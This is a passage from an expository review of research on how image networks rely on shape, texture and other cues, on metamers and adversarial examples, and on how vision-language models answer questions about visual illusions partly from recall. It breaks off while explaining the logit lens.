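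Geirhos and colleagues tested people and networks on images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that most later studies also use, labelled a cat with elephant skin an Indian elephant, and its top three guesses included no kind of cat. The researchers concluded that networks and people classify by fundamentally different strategies, and that the networks are biased towards texture.

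The researchers also showed why a network might learn to rely on texture. A variant of ResNet-50 that could see only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, and not how they fitted together, had the right ImageNet category among its five best guesses 70.0% of the time, compared with 92.9% for the ordinary version. Small surface details are therefore enough to do fairly well on ImageNet. The researchers then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the category. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures had a shape bias of 81%, so even the original evidence did not show that convolutional networks have to prefer texture.

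### Removing one cue at a time

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue that a conflict between cues is the wrong test. A system may follow the more conspicuous cue in a hybrid but hardly need that cue in an ordinary photograph. The hybrids also contained more texture than shape, because style transfer covers the background as well as the object. Some of the "textures" were full of shapes. The one for bottles, for example, was a photograph of many bottles side by side. The human participants clicked on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

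Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time in ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted global shape by cutting each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the squares, and local shape by doing the same with a 6 by 6 grid. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the picture to grey. The twenty human participants chose from a list of category names instead of icons. The table shows the share of its original accuracy that each system kept.

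| System | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet, a convolutional network | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| ViT, a transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
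| CLIP, a transformer trained to match images with captions | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when texture was reduced, but only 28% when small squares of the image were out of place. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape, and that better training greatly reduces this dependence. Newer training methods raised the 28% to 62% with the same architecture.

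The evidence against texture bias is weaker than these numbers suggest, because the two treatments were not equally severe. In the researchers' own measurements on 800 photographs, smoothing at nearly the same setting left about half of the fine detail, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape information. A network will usually do better after losing half of one cue than after losing most of another, whichever cue it relies on more. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the squares, which Burgert and colleagues acknowledge could harm a network's performance for reasons unrelated to shape.

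People and networks saw the same pictures, so they can be compared even if the treatments weren't equally severe. The basic ResNet-50 lost about ten times as much accuracy as people did when texture was reduced, five times as much when global shape was disrupted, and three times as much when local shape was disrupted. So it depended on texture far more than people do, but it was also more fragile than people when either kind of shape was disrupted. People seem to recognise an object from whichever cues remain, and a network with basic training is much less able to do this.

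### What the shape-bias score measures

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, object to both the hybrid pictures and the score. Many hybrids don't show their cues clearly. In a keyboard with elephant texture, for example, the keyboard is unrecognisable. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to name the cues and measured their agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.73 for the shapes but only 0.29 for the textures. If people can't tell what a texture is meant to be, their failure to choose it is weak evidence about their preference. Geirhos and colleagues had themselves noted that a substantial fraction of the hybrids seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise.

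The score also depends on which labels count as possible answers. Shown a picture with a cat's shape and a dog's texture, a network that has learned 1,000 categories might rank "rabbit" first, "cat" second and "dog" third. If only "cat" and "dog" are allowed, its answer is counted as "cat", a choice based on shape. Kim and colleagues report that when all labels were allowed, convolutional networks chose the shape label for 4% of hybrids on average and the texture label for 21%. With restricted labels, the figures were 20% and 30%. Calculated from these averages, the shape bias would be 16% with all labels and 40% with the restricted set, for the same networks and pictures.

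Another problem is that the score is a ratio. A network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right scores 8 / (8 + 2) = 80%. A network that gets 80% of shapes and 20% of textures right also scores 80%, although it is right ten times as often on each cue. A network's score can therefore rise even if its use of shape stays the same or declines, as long as its use of texture declines proportionally more. Kim and colleagues found what looks like an example. When they stored the numbers inside several ResNets less and less precisely, the networks became less accurate at ordinary recognition, but their shape bias on the hybrids rose.

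The replacement benchmark, REFINED-BIAS, has 6,000 pictures in 20 categories, half of them easiest to identify by shape (such as clocks and hourglasses) and half by texture (such as strawberries and brain coral). It scores each cue separately by where the network ranks the correct label among all the labels. First place earns 1, second place 1/2 and hundredth place 1/100, and the average over all the pictures is the network's sensitivity to that cue. The benchmark reports both sensitivities alongside any ratio computed from them. On this measure, a standard ResNet-50 has almost no preference, with texture making up 0.49 of the two sensitivities' total, compared with 0.77 on the hybrids.

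REFINED-BIAS also has weaknesses. Kim and colleagues validated it partly by checking that networks trained in ways that should favour shape scored higher on shape, which assumes that the training had the expected effect. Because the categories were chosen for having one especially informative cue, the benchmark measures how well a network can use an informative cue rather than which cue it would follow in a picture that offers both.

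### What survives of the texture claim

Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025), in *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, also measured each cue separately, without style transfer, but their results support the original finding. To isolate shape, they let colours spread within the outlines of a photograph until the texture disappeared. To isolate texture, they divided the picture into 32 irregular cells and filled each with a randomly chosen piece of the same picture. Across 43 networks, shape bias measured this way correlated strongly with shape bias measured on the hybrid images. Convolutional networks tended to favour texture, while transformers relied almost equally on shape and texture.

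Results for an individual network can be nearly the reverse of those of Burgert and colleagues. In the study by Heinert and colleagues, ResNet-101, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, recognised 85% of the pictures with shuffled pieces but only 33% of those with the texture smoothed away. The basic ResNet-50 tested by Burgert and colleagues coped well with smoothing and badly with shuffling. Both studies cut the pictures into a similar number of pieces, so the number of pieces alone can't explain the difference. More likely reasons are that Heinert and colleagues smoothed the pictures much more heavily, that irregular pieces disrupt a picture differently from square ones, and that the networks were trained differently. Because the results depend so much on the method, no single number can measure how much a network relies on texture.

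On hybrid pictures, convolutional networks with standard ImageNet training follow the texture much more often than people do, and none of the critics dispute those counts. But the claims that such networks ignore shape and that convolution makes them prefer texture have not held up. It is also doubtful that "texture" is the right word for what they use. The basic ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy when images were cut into squares about 75 pixels wide and shuffled, but only 28% when the squares were about 37 pixels wide. Much of what it uses therefore seems to be features such as an ear or a wheel, which are larger than a patch of fur but smaller than a whole object. Whether these count as texture or local shape is partly a matter of definition.

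### Where shape bias comes from

The preference for texture may come from something other than convolution itself. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, varied the possible causes separately. They first tested whether shape is harder for convolutional networks to learn. One test used Navon figures, in which many copies of a small letter form one large letter, such as an H made of Fs. The comparison is fair because the large and small letters differ only in scale. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones.

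The largest effect came from augmentation, which means randomly altering training pictures to add variety. One standard alteration is to cut out a random part of the picture, sometimes as little as 8% of it, and enlarge it to full size. A small piece of a dog contains plenty of fur but little of the dog's outline, so a network trained this way learns that texture is the more dependable cue. Replacing these random crops with the centre of each picture raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%. Hermann and colleagues then added other alterations one at a time, keeping the earlier ones.

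| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with random crops | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Adding random changes of colour | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Adding blur | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| Adding visual noise | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Keeping at least 64% of each picture | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Altering more of the pictures | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| Training three times as long | 62.2% | 71.1% |

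By the end, the same architecture followed shape more often than texture, without any training on repainted pictures. It also lost 5.5 points of accuracy on ImageNet, as expected if texture is useful there.

The training objective, meaning what the network has to get right, had a smaller effect. A ResNet-50 trained to work out how far a picture had been rotated reached a shape bias of 32.3%, compared with 21.9% for one trained on category labels in the same experiment. SimCLR, a method that trains a network to give similar representations to two altered versions of one picture, reached 37.0%. SimCLR's more human-like result probably came from the alterations rather than from learning without labels, because a network that learned from labels with the same alterations reached 40.4%.

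Architecture had only a small effect in these experiments when training stayed the same. Hermann and colleagues measured a shape bias of 23.2% in a ResNet-50 and 20.2% in a version that replaced convolutions with attention, the operation that transformers use. Three networks designed to imitate the primate visual system ranged from 14.9% to 36.7%. Attention alone is therefore unlikely to explain why transformers were closer to balance in the comparison by Heinert and colleagues, which used finished networks with different training histories. Burgert and colleagues likewise found that the transformer ViT resembled the ResNet-50 with newer training. Architecture still has some influence, since EfficientNet kept only 24% of its accuracy under local shuffling despite its modern training.

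Spreading out the points that each filter samples, so that it covers a larger area, can change a network's shape bias. Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, tested such a network trained on ImageNet. It did better than the ordinary version on sketches (57.6% against 54.5%) and silhouettes (95.0% against 92.9%), but much worse on dog breeds (45.0% against 71.5%). Many breeds have similar outlines but different coats, so relying on texture makes sense for that task.

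A network can also contain information about shape without using it in its answer. Hermann and colleagues fitted linear probes to the last convolutional layer of networks trained on ordinary photographs. From AlexNet's representations of the hybrids, the probes identified the shape 77.9% of the time and the texture 65.6% of the time, although AlexNet's own answers followed the texture more often. For ResNet-50, the probes identified the shape 66.2% of the time and the texture 80.9% of the time. Some of the shape information was lost in the later layers, which turn the representation into a label, so the bias of these networks comes partly from which information those layers learn to use.

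### Training networks on a child's visual input

Infants first see the world as blurry and pale, and their sight sharpens only gradually. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, tested whether this early stage helps to produce the human preference for shape. From experiments on people between birth and the age of 25, they estimated how the ability to see fine detail, colour, and faint differences between light and dark (contrast sensitivity) develops. They then degraded a network's training pictures to match vision at a simulated age that rose during training.

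A program simulates low contrast sensitivity by breaking each picture into overlapping coarse and fine wave patterns and deleting those weaker than a threshold. At first only the strongest patterns remain, and these mostly carry the overall structure of the scene. The threshold falls as the simulated age rises, so the program gradually keeps weaker patterns, which carry more of the texture.

On ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63%. One developmental schedule raised the shape bias to 0.70 and the accuracy to 65%. Another raised the shape bias to 0.90, about the level of a four-year-old child, but with somewhat lower accuracy. Lu and colleagues chose both schedules for their balance of accuracy and shape bias on a smaller set of photographs, then applied them to ecoset without further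 adjustment. Networks that received the same degraded pictures in random order gained less, so the order of the pictures mattered as well as their variety.

Contrast sensitivity had by far the largest effect. The shape bias was 0.85 when all three abilities developed, 0.73 with only contrast sensitivity developing, 0.44 with sharpness and colour, and 0.41 with only sharpness. This helps to explain the weaker results that Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025) reported in *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*. Their schedule included sharpness and colour but not contrast. They trained networks without labels on video from a camera worn on a child's head, encouraging the networks to represent neighbouring frames similarly.

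Four kinds of network trained on the infant schedule gained between 0 and 9 points of shape bias over standard training, but all of them still followed texture more often than shape. The test covered only three categories. On silhouettes, one network did better than its standard counterpart, two did the same and one did worse. The schedule improved the networks' recognition of damaged pictures more clearly than it increased their shape bias.

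A network with a high shape bias on hybrid pictures may still fail to recognise shapes elsewhere. Lu and colleagues also used a test in which the elements of a scene, such as its buildings or trees, together form the outline of an unrelated object. An ordinary ResNet-50 found 8.7% of these hidden shapes. A ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs, which scores high on the hybrids, found only 14.3%, and the network with the most shape-oriented developmental schedule found 36.2%. All three fell well short of people, who find such shapes easily.

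These experiments show that early limits on vision can produce a shape bias in a network, which makes it more plausible that the same limits help produce one in children. But a child also handles objects, moves around them and hears their names, and any of these could also produce a shape bias. Lu and colleagues don't claim that their altered pictures show what an infant sees.

### Different tasks, different cues

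Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet-50s by the same basic method on five sets of everyday photographs, five of medical images, and five of aerial and satellite images. They then weakened shape, texture and colour one at a time.

| Type of image | Cue on which the networks relied especially |
|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | Local shape |
| Medical images | Colour, except in a set of grey chest images |
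| Aerial and satellite images | Texture, and to a lesser extent colour |

A stained tissue sample may differ from a healthy one mainly in colour, and a field differs from a housing estate mainly in its repeating pattern. With the same architecture and basic method, the networks learned to use whatever separated the categories. The experiment shows that a network's reliance on a cue in one domain is a poor guide to its reliance in another. It doesn't show whether the pictures or the categories mattered more, because the researchers changed both. Someone who expects a network to rely mostly on outlines in satellite images, as people do with everyday objects, will often be wrong.

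### Pictures that only the network recognises

All of these tests check whether a network uses features that people can name, so they can't reveal a feature that nobody has thought to test. Model metamers avoid this limitation because the network determines what the picture contains. Metamers are physically different inputs that a system treats as the same. The classic examples are colours that look identical to people but consist of different wavelengths of light.

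A network has metamers because its layers discard information. Suppose a layer records only the average brightness of two neighbouring pixels. Values of 3 and 5 average to 4, as do values of 8 and 0, so nothing after that layer can tell the two pairs apart. Recognition requires discarding information, since a dog has to count as a dog in any light and from any angle. Neuroscientists use the term "invariance" for a difference that a system disregards like this.

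To make a metamer, researchers show a network a photograph, of a bear for example, and record the network's representation of it at one layer. They then start with random noise and repeatedly adjust the pixels to bring the noise's representation at that layer closer to the photograph's. When the two match, every later layer responds to the new image as it does to the photograph, so the network labels it "bear". If the network ignores the same things people ignore, the new image should look like a bear to people too, perhaps in a different pose or light.

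Jenelle Feather, a neuroscientist then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and her colleagues ran this test on many image and sound networks in 2023. According to the MIT News article *Study*, most of the images looked like random pixels, and most of the sounds like unintelligible noise. People usually failed to put them in the same category as the original. They did worst on metamers made from late layers, which have discarded the most information.

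When Feather and colleagues gave one network's metamers to another network, the second recognised them no better than people did. This rules out the idea that networks share a single way of seeing that differs from the human way. Any two networks can agree on photographs of bears and still disagree about which other images are equivalent to a bear, because each has learned to ignore some differences that the other does not. They need not have learned this from any property of bears. If a network never sees random-looking images in training, nothing teaches it to exclude them from the category.

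For the same reason, metamers are weak evidence of how a network treats ordinary photographs. They prove that its category "bear" includes images no human would call a bear, but a camera may never produce such images. They are most useful for predicting how a network will handle unusual inputs, including ones designed to mislead it.

### Changes that sway networks and, slightly, people

An adversarial example is a picture that someone has deliberately altered so slightly that it looks unchanged to people, but the network's answer changes. This is the reverse of a metamer, where the picture changes beyond recognition but the network's answer stays the same. A photograph contains many thousands of pixel values, so changes too small to notice can add up to a large effect on the output if nearly all of them push it in the same direction. Random noise of the same strength has much less effect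 because its changes mostly cancel out.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed that the tiny image changes that fool networks alter patterns that really do help to predict the category. Many researchers had at first regarded these errors as a malfunction. In their account, photographs of cats contain faint regularities that people don't use. Training a network only for accuracy doesn't favour whiskers over a faint pattern that predicts "cat" equally well.

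In the main experiment of "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (2019), training pictures were altered slightly so that a network mistook each one for another category, and each was then labelled with that category. To a person, the labels looked wrong, with a dog labelled "cat", for example. Yet a new network trained only on these pictures classified ordinary, unaltered photographs far better than chance. The tiny changes must therefore have contained patterns that help identify real cats. Preetum Nakkiran replied in the same year that he could construct adversarial examples without such useful patterns, so faint but useful patterns explain only some adversarial examples.

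People also seem to make some use of these patterns, because changes designed to mislead networks can affect human judgements. In 2018 Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues showed people photographs altered to mislead a group of networks. Each photograph appeared for less than a tenth of a second, followed by a mask, and people had to choose between two categories. They made more mistakes on these photographs than on ones with the same changes added upside down, which add as much noise but don't mislead networks. When a photograph belonged to neither category, the changes shifted people's choices towards the category they were designed to suggest.

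Such short viewing times leave open whether the changes affect people only when they can't look properly. Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit. They showed people two altered copies of the same photograph, such as a vase of flowers, and asked which looked more like a cat. One copy had been altered to push a network's answer towards "cat" and the other towards a different category. People chose the "cat" copy more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 on a scale from 0 to 255. The effect on people was small, whereas changes of this kind can reverse a network's answer. People had to choose one of the copies, so the result shows that they are sensitive to the changes but doesn't show that anyone saw a cat.

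Veerabadran and colleagues attribute the effect to statistical regularities of natural images that influence both people and networks. If they are right, people also register some of the patterns that mislead networks but give them very little weight. This suggests that training could bring networks closer to people by changing how much weight networks give such patterns. The developmental schedule of Lu and colleagues raised a network's accuracy under one strong form of attack from 11% to 39%, although the network had not trained on such attacks. MIT News reports that adversarial training, which adds altered pictures with their correct labels to the training data, makes a network's metamers more recognisable to people, though still less so than the original photographs.

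Researchers don't know why adversarial training has this effect on metamers. Feather and colleagues found that the effect did not depend on how well the training protected a network from attack. A stronger preference for shape might explain it, but the evidence is mixed. Adversarial training sharply raises the shape bias on hybrid pictures, yet on REFINED-BIAS, Kim and colleagues found no significant change in preference across 12 adversarially trained networks. If REFINED-BIAS is the better measure, what a network ignores can become more human-like without a shift from texture towards shape.

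## Visual illusions in models trained on images and text

PredNet learned from video without captions, so it could not have learned from text which way the snakes in the Rotating Snakes illusion appear to turn. Vision-language models learn from huge collections of pictures and text that include the famous illusions and explanations of them. If a model answers that one line of the Müller-Lyer figure looks longer, it may be responding to the lines and fins in the picture, or it may have recognised the figure and repeated what people write about it.

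A model can answer questions about a familiar line-length illusion from recall, without comparing the lines. Explanations of such an illusion typically state that the lines look unequal but are the same length. A model that has learned this can answer "longer" when asked how a line looks and "the same" when asked about the actual lengths. A physically correct answer is therefore no better evidence that the model compared the lines than an illusory one. To distinguish comparison from recall, researchers change the figure so that the usual explanation no longer fits it.

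### Stock answers to altered figures

In *The Illusion-Illusion*, Ullman (2024) altered ten well-known illusions so that they were no longer illusions. In his Müller-Lyer figure, one line really is far longer than the other. His version of the duck-rabbit, a drawing that people can see as either animal, shows only a duck. He also drew simpler control images and asked eight models one question about each picture.

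GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro recognised most of the real illusions, but they also treated most of the altered figures as illusions. When Ullman began the question with "In the following visual illusion", they treated all or nearly all of the altered figures as illusions. They reported illusions in some of the control images too. The other five models did poorly on every kind of picture, so their errors are weak evidence about recall. The test was small and took place in 2024, but later work found the same problem in newer models.

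Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 27 classic illusions in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*. For each illusion, they made altered versions in which the usual answer is wrong, for example because the two lines differ in length. They also made plain versions of the original and altered pictures, without the fins, circles or backgrounds that cause the illusion. They asked each question in two opposite forms ("Are they the same?" and "Are they different?") and counted a model as correct on a picture only if it answered both correctly. The table gives the results for five models.

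| Model | Original illusion | Altered illusion | Plain original | Plain altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 4.5% | 96.6% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.5% | 20.9% | 92.1% | 50.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9% | 27.6% | 89.0% | 49.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5% | 50.7% | 83.8% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.4% | 14.1% | 74.5% | 10.7% |

GPT-5 got only about half of the altered figures right even in their plain versions, without the fins or circles, so some of its errors come from failing to see the difference. With the fins or circles in place, it got almost none right. Sun and colleagues divide the drop in accuracy on the illusions (87 points for GPT-5) by the drop on the plain figures (44 points), and take the ratio of 1.97 as a sign that memory overrides vision. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the ratio is 0.13, which they attribute to weak vision. But low ratios are hard to interpret.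 Qwen2.5-VL-3B got only 22.4% of the original illusions right, so its accuracy could not have dropped by more than 22.4 points, whatever the cause.

An illusion can also hide a real difference. If the line that looks shorter is made slightly longer, the two lines may look equal. Sun and colleagues therefore collected human judgements for some of the figures to find out which changes people can see. Many models still gave the stock answer even when people could detect the change about 95% of the time.

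When GPT-5 was told to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully, its accuracy on illusions of size rose by 64 points for altered figures but fell by 84 for the originals. Sun and colleagues conclude that the instruction switches the model from recall to visual analysis. But a model that had merely changed its default answer from "same" to "different" would produce the same result. So would a model that was subject to the illusion, because equal lines would look different to it. Asking only whether the lines are the same or different can't distinguish between these explanations.

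Other researchers found the same stock answers in a 2026 competition based on these figures. In *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer*, Wang and Wang (2026) gave models from Google's Gemini Flash family tools for drawing on a picture. To check whether a line was straight, a model usually drew a straight reference line in the right place, but it often answered that the line in the figure was straight even when that line clearly curved away from the reference. Wang and Wang suggest that nearly all the illusion figures in the training data are genuine, so models have had little chance to learn that a figure can look like an illusion without being one.

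Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding*, reached 90.48% accuracy on the competition's 630 test images with Claude Opus 4.6. They reworded the questions and, for most types of illusion, removed or weakened the features that cause it. To compare two discs, for example, they cut away the surrounding circles and laid a mirror image of one disc over the other, so that any difference in size appeared as a ring. The model could evidently detect many differences in figures that no longer resembled the illusion. But an overlay also makes the comparison easier, so recall may not explain all of the original difficulty.

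### Twenty-five illusions and eight wordings

Eiji Watanabe, the neuroscientist who led the PredNet study, designed a test of whether a model's answers depend on the picture. For *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (2026), he drew 25 illusions in three versions. The normal version is the usual illusion. In the reversed version, the parts that cause the illusion are arranged to suggest the opposite answer. For example, the Müller-Lyer fins change places. The control version leaves those parts out. He drew each version of each illusion four times, with different colours, sizes and positions, which made 300 images.

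He asked about every image in eight ways, which he calls an instruction ladder. For the Müller-Lyer figure, they run as follows.

| What the model is told | What it is asked |
|---|---|
| A false fact: one line is slightly longer (the one that should look shorter) | Which line looks longer? |
| Nothing | Which line looks longer? |
| Not to be fooled by appearances | Which line looks longer? |
| Nothing | Which line is actually longer? |
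| That the figure is an illusion | Which line looks longer? |
| That it is an illusion of length | Which line looks longer? |
| The name of the illusion | Which line looks longer? |
| The truth: the lines are the same length | Which line looks longer? |

Watanabe tested two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, each with and without "thinking", which lets a model write out some reasoning before it answers. He used three paraphrases of each wording and repeated every question 16 times, which gave 300 × 8 × 3 × 16 = 115,200 answers for each of the four combinations of model and thinking mode, or 460,800 in all.

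For 13 of the illusions, the model had to choose a side, such as "top" or "bottom", or answer "same". The measure of direction is

D = n_ill / (n_ill + n_other)

where n_ill is the number of answers that name the side favoured by the illusion, and n_other is the number that name the other side. The calculation pools the normal and reversed images and leaves out "same".

Pooling the normal and reversed images cancels any preference for one side. Suppose the illusion answer is "top" for 100 normal images and "bottom" for 100 reversed ones. A model that always answers "top" gives the illusion answer for all of the normal images and none of the reversed ones, so D is 100 / 200 = 0.5. A model that always gives the illusion answer has a D of 1. A model that tends to answer "top" but is also influenced by the fins might answer "top" for 90 of the normal images and 70 of the reversed ones. It then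 gives 90 + 30 = 120 illusion answers, so D is 120 / 200 = 0.6.

The other 12 illusions had yes-or-no questions, such as whether a figure contains a triangle. Reversal doesn't change the expected answer to these, so Watanabe subtracted the share of illusion answers on the control images from the share on the illusion images. If a model answers "yes" to the triangle question equally often for both sets, the difference is 0 and the answer must come from something the two sets share.

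### What followed the picture and what did not

The table gives the main results. In the last column, an illusion counts if the picture had a statistically clear effect after the model was told the truth.

| Setting | Illusion answers when asked for the physical fact | Illusion answers when told the truth and asked how it looks | Average D when told the truth | Illusions with a clear effect of the picture |
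|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, thinking off | 13% | 71% | 0.55 | 6 of 25 |
| Haiku, thinking on | 3% | 81% | 0.77 | 14 of 25 |
| Sonnet, thinking off | 0.4% | 89% | 0.81 | 13 of 25 |
| Sonnet, thinking on | 0.6% | 87% | 0.85 | 16 of 25 |

Illusion answers almost disappeared when the question was about the physical fact and returned when it was about appearance. Telling the models that the figure was an illusion, which illusion it was, or even the truth did not reduce illusion answers. People also still see illusions after learning the truth. But the share of illusion answers can mislead. Haiku without thinking had a share of 71%, yet its choice of side was close to chance.

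The correct answers about physical fact are also weaker evidence than they seem. In all the illusion images, the things being compared are equal, so "same" is both the correct answer and the stock one. Watanabe included real differences of 10% only in control images, where the models detected them in 77% to 100% of cases. He did not test whether the models could detect a real difference with the fins in place, a task GPT-5 failed in tests by Sun and colleagues.

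The effect varied greatly between illusions. These are some of the D values for the two models with thinking on, after they were told the truth.

| Illusion | What people see | Sonnet | Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller-Lyer | the line with outward fins looks longer | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Ebbinghaus | a disc looks larger among small discs than among large ones | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Simultaneous contrast | a grey patch looks lighter on a dark background | 1.00 | 0.97 |
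| Ponzo | of two equal lines between converging rails, the one where the rails are closer looks longer | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| Jastrow | one of two identical curved strips looks longer | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Vertical-horizontal | a vertical line looks longer than an equal horizontal one | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Sonnet may be familiar with the Ponzo figure despite its result, because a model that had memorised "the upper line looks longer" and repeated this for every version would also score 0.5. Watanabe says that the direction people would see in the reversed version of the vertical-horizontal figure is uncertain, so a D of 0.5 is hard to interpret for that figure.

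On four of the yes-or-no figures, the models gave the illusion answer about as often for the control images as for the illusions. Both models almost always reported motion in the controls for the Ouchi pattern and the Pinna-Brelstaff rings, two figures that appear to move, although the controls lacked the features that cause the motion. They called a set of untwisted circles a spiral, and they reported a triangle in 90% to 100% of cases when the pieces that normally suggest one were turned to face outwards. The most likely explanation is that the models recognised the figures.

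The control figure for the rotating snakes illusion looks still to people, but in 92% to 100% of cases both models described it as rotating. PredNet predicted almost no motion in a similar control. For the illusion itself, the direction given by Sonnet with thinking changed correctly when the order of light and dark segments was reversed, with a D of 0.99 for the neutral question. Haiku gave the same direction for both orders. Sonnet could therefore be reporting motion because it recognises the figure, but the direction it gives depends on details of the picture.

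The responses to the false fact were further evidence that the picture affects Sonnet's answers. On control images, Sonnet usually named whichever side Watanabe had said was larger. On illusion images, it usually named the side favoured by the illusion, even though the statement named the other side. Haiku without thinking tended to contradict the statement even on control images, perhaps because the question continued with "Even so". Its answers therefore can't be interpreted in the same way.

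Watanabe did not test his drawings on people. He took the direction of each illusion from earlier research, and some drawings may affect people less than the standard figures do. Both models come from the same developer, whose tool Claude Code he also used to prepare the code, the analysis and drafts of the paper. He has released the images and all the models' answers for others to check.

### A figure that models cannot name

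One way around the recall problem is to use an illusion that few people have written about. *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues, 2026) used a figure that Eiji Watanabe published online in 2018. A short line inside a circle at the lower left slopes upwards at 23.5 degrees, and 11 dots run down the right edge. If extended, the line would hit the top dot, but people tend to choose one much lower. A 1968 experiment found a related effect, in which nearly horizontal lines look closer to horizontal than they are.

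The researchers asked 131 people and five models which dot the line would hit, counting once from the top and once from the bottom. Only six people chose the top dot when counting from the top, and the models did so in 2 of 299 trials. The researchers averaged the errors from the two questions into an index, where 0 is correct and 10 is the largest possible error. The table converts both answers to positions from the top and includes the score a model would get by answering "5" to both questions regardless of the image.

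| Who answered | Position when counting from the top | Position when counting from the bottom | Error index |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.65 | 5.64 | 4.15 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 5.22 | 6.60 | 4.91 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.78 | 7.14 | 4.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.30 | 8.03 | 5.17 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7.10 | 7.00 | 6.04 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 8.03 | 9.52 | 7.78 |
| "5" to both questions | 5.00 | 7.00 | 5.00 |

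All five models erred in the same direction as people, but the correct dot was at the end of the column, so every error had to be in that direction. Three models scored within 0.2 of the index they would get by answering "5" both times, and random guessing would also average 5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered about 4 whichever end it counted from, so its two answers indicate different dots. Gemini's two answers indicate the same dot, but it is well below the human average. These results therefore don't show that the models share the human bias, even in the weakest sense. Watanabe and colleagues recommend that future tests put the correct dot in the middle of the column.

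To test for recall, the researchers asked four models to name the figure. None named it in 80 attempts, while Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 named the Müller-Lyer, Poggendorff and Kanizsa figures every time. Those two models were therefore unlikely to be repeating an explanation of this illusion. The check is less informative for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the model whose internals the researchers later examined. It named the Müller-Lyer figure in only 2 of 20 attempts and the Kanizsa figure in none, so its failure to name a picture is weak evidence that the picture was absent from its training data.

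The researchers also tested whether different prompts would change Qwen2.5-VL-32B's answer. Its average answer when counting from the top was 5.45. Naming the illusion, asking the model to ignore prior knowledge, or asking it first to describe the slope of the line left the average between 5.10 and 5.35. None of 390 prompts that gave the model a role, such as architect or hunter, moved its answers towards the top. But when the prompt disclosed the correct dot and then asked for the model's own visual estimate, the average fell to 1.35. Human illusions persist after people learn the correct answer, so the model's behaviour is a poor match for a human illusion.

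### Reading the layers of a model

Qwen2.5-VL-32B consists of a vision encoder, which processes the picture, and a 64-layer language model. Watanabe and colleagues fitted linear probes to the encoder's output for 68 similar pictures with lines at 17 different angles. On average, the probes' estimates of which dot the line pointed to were off by 0.71 dots. The model's own answers to the original picture were off by 4.22 dots when counting from the top and 5.60 when counting from the bottom.

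The encoder therefore passes on enough information to find the right dot. But the comparison is uneven, because the probes' error is averaged over many pictures, while the model's comes from one picture whose answer lies at the end of the column. An accurate probe also doesn't prove that the encoder is free of the bias. If the encoder represented every line as 20% flatter than it is, so that 20 degrees became 16 and 30 became 24, a probe trained to predict the true angle would learn to multiply by 1.25 and would be exactly right.

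To find out where in the language model the answer changes, the researchers used a method called the logit lens. A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word or, here, a digit. At the last layer, it computes the probability of each possible next token as

p = softmax(W × h)

where h is the last layer's representation at the current position (after rescaling), W holds one row of weights for each token, and softmax turns the resulting scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The logit lens applies the same calculation to h from an earlier layer. It shows which token the model would favour if it stopped there.

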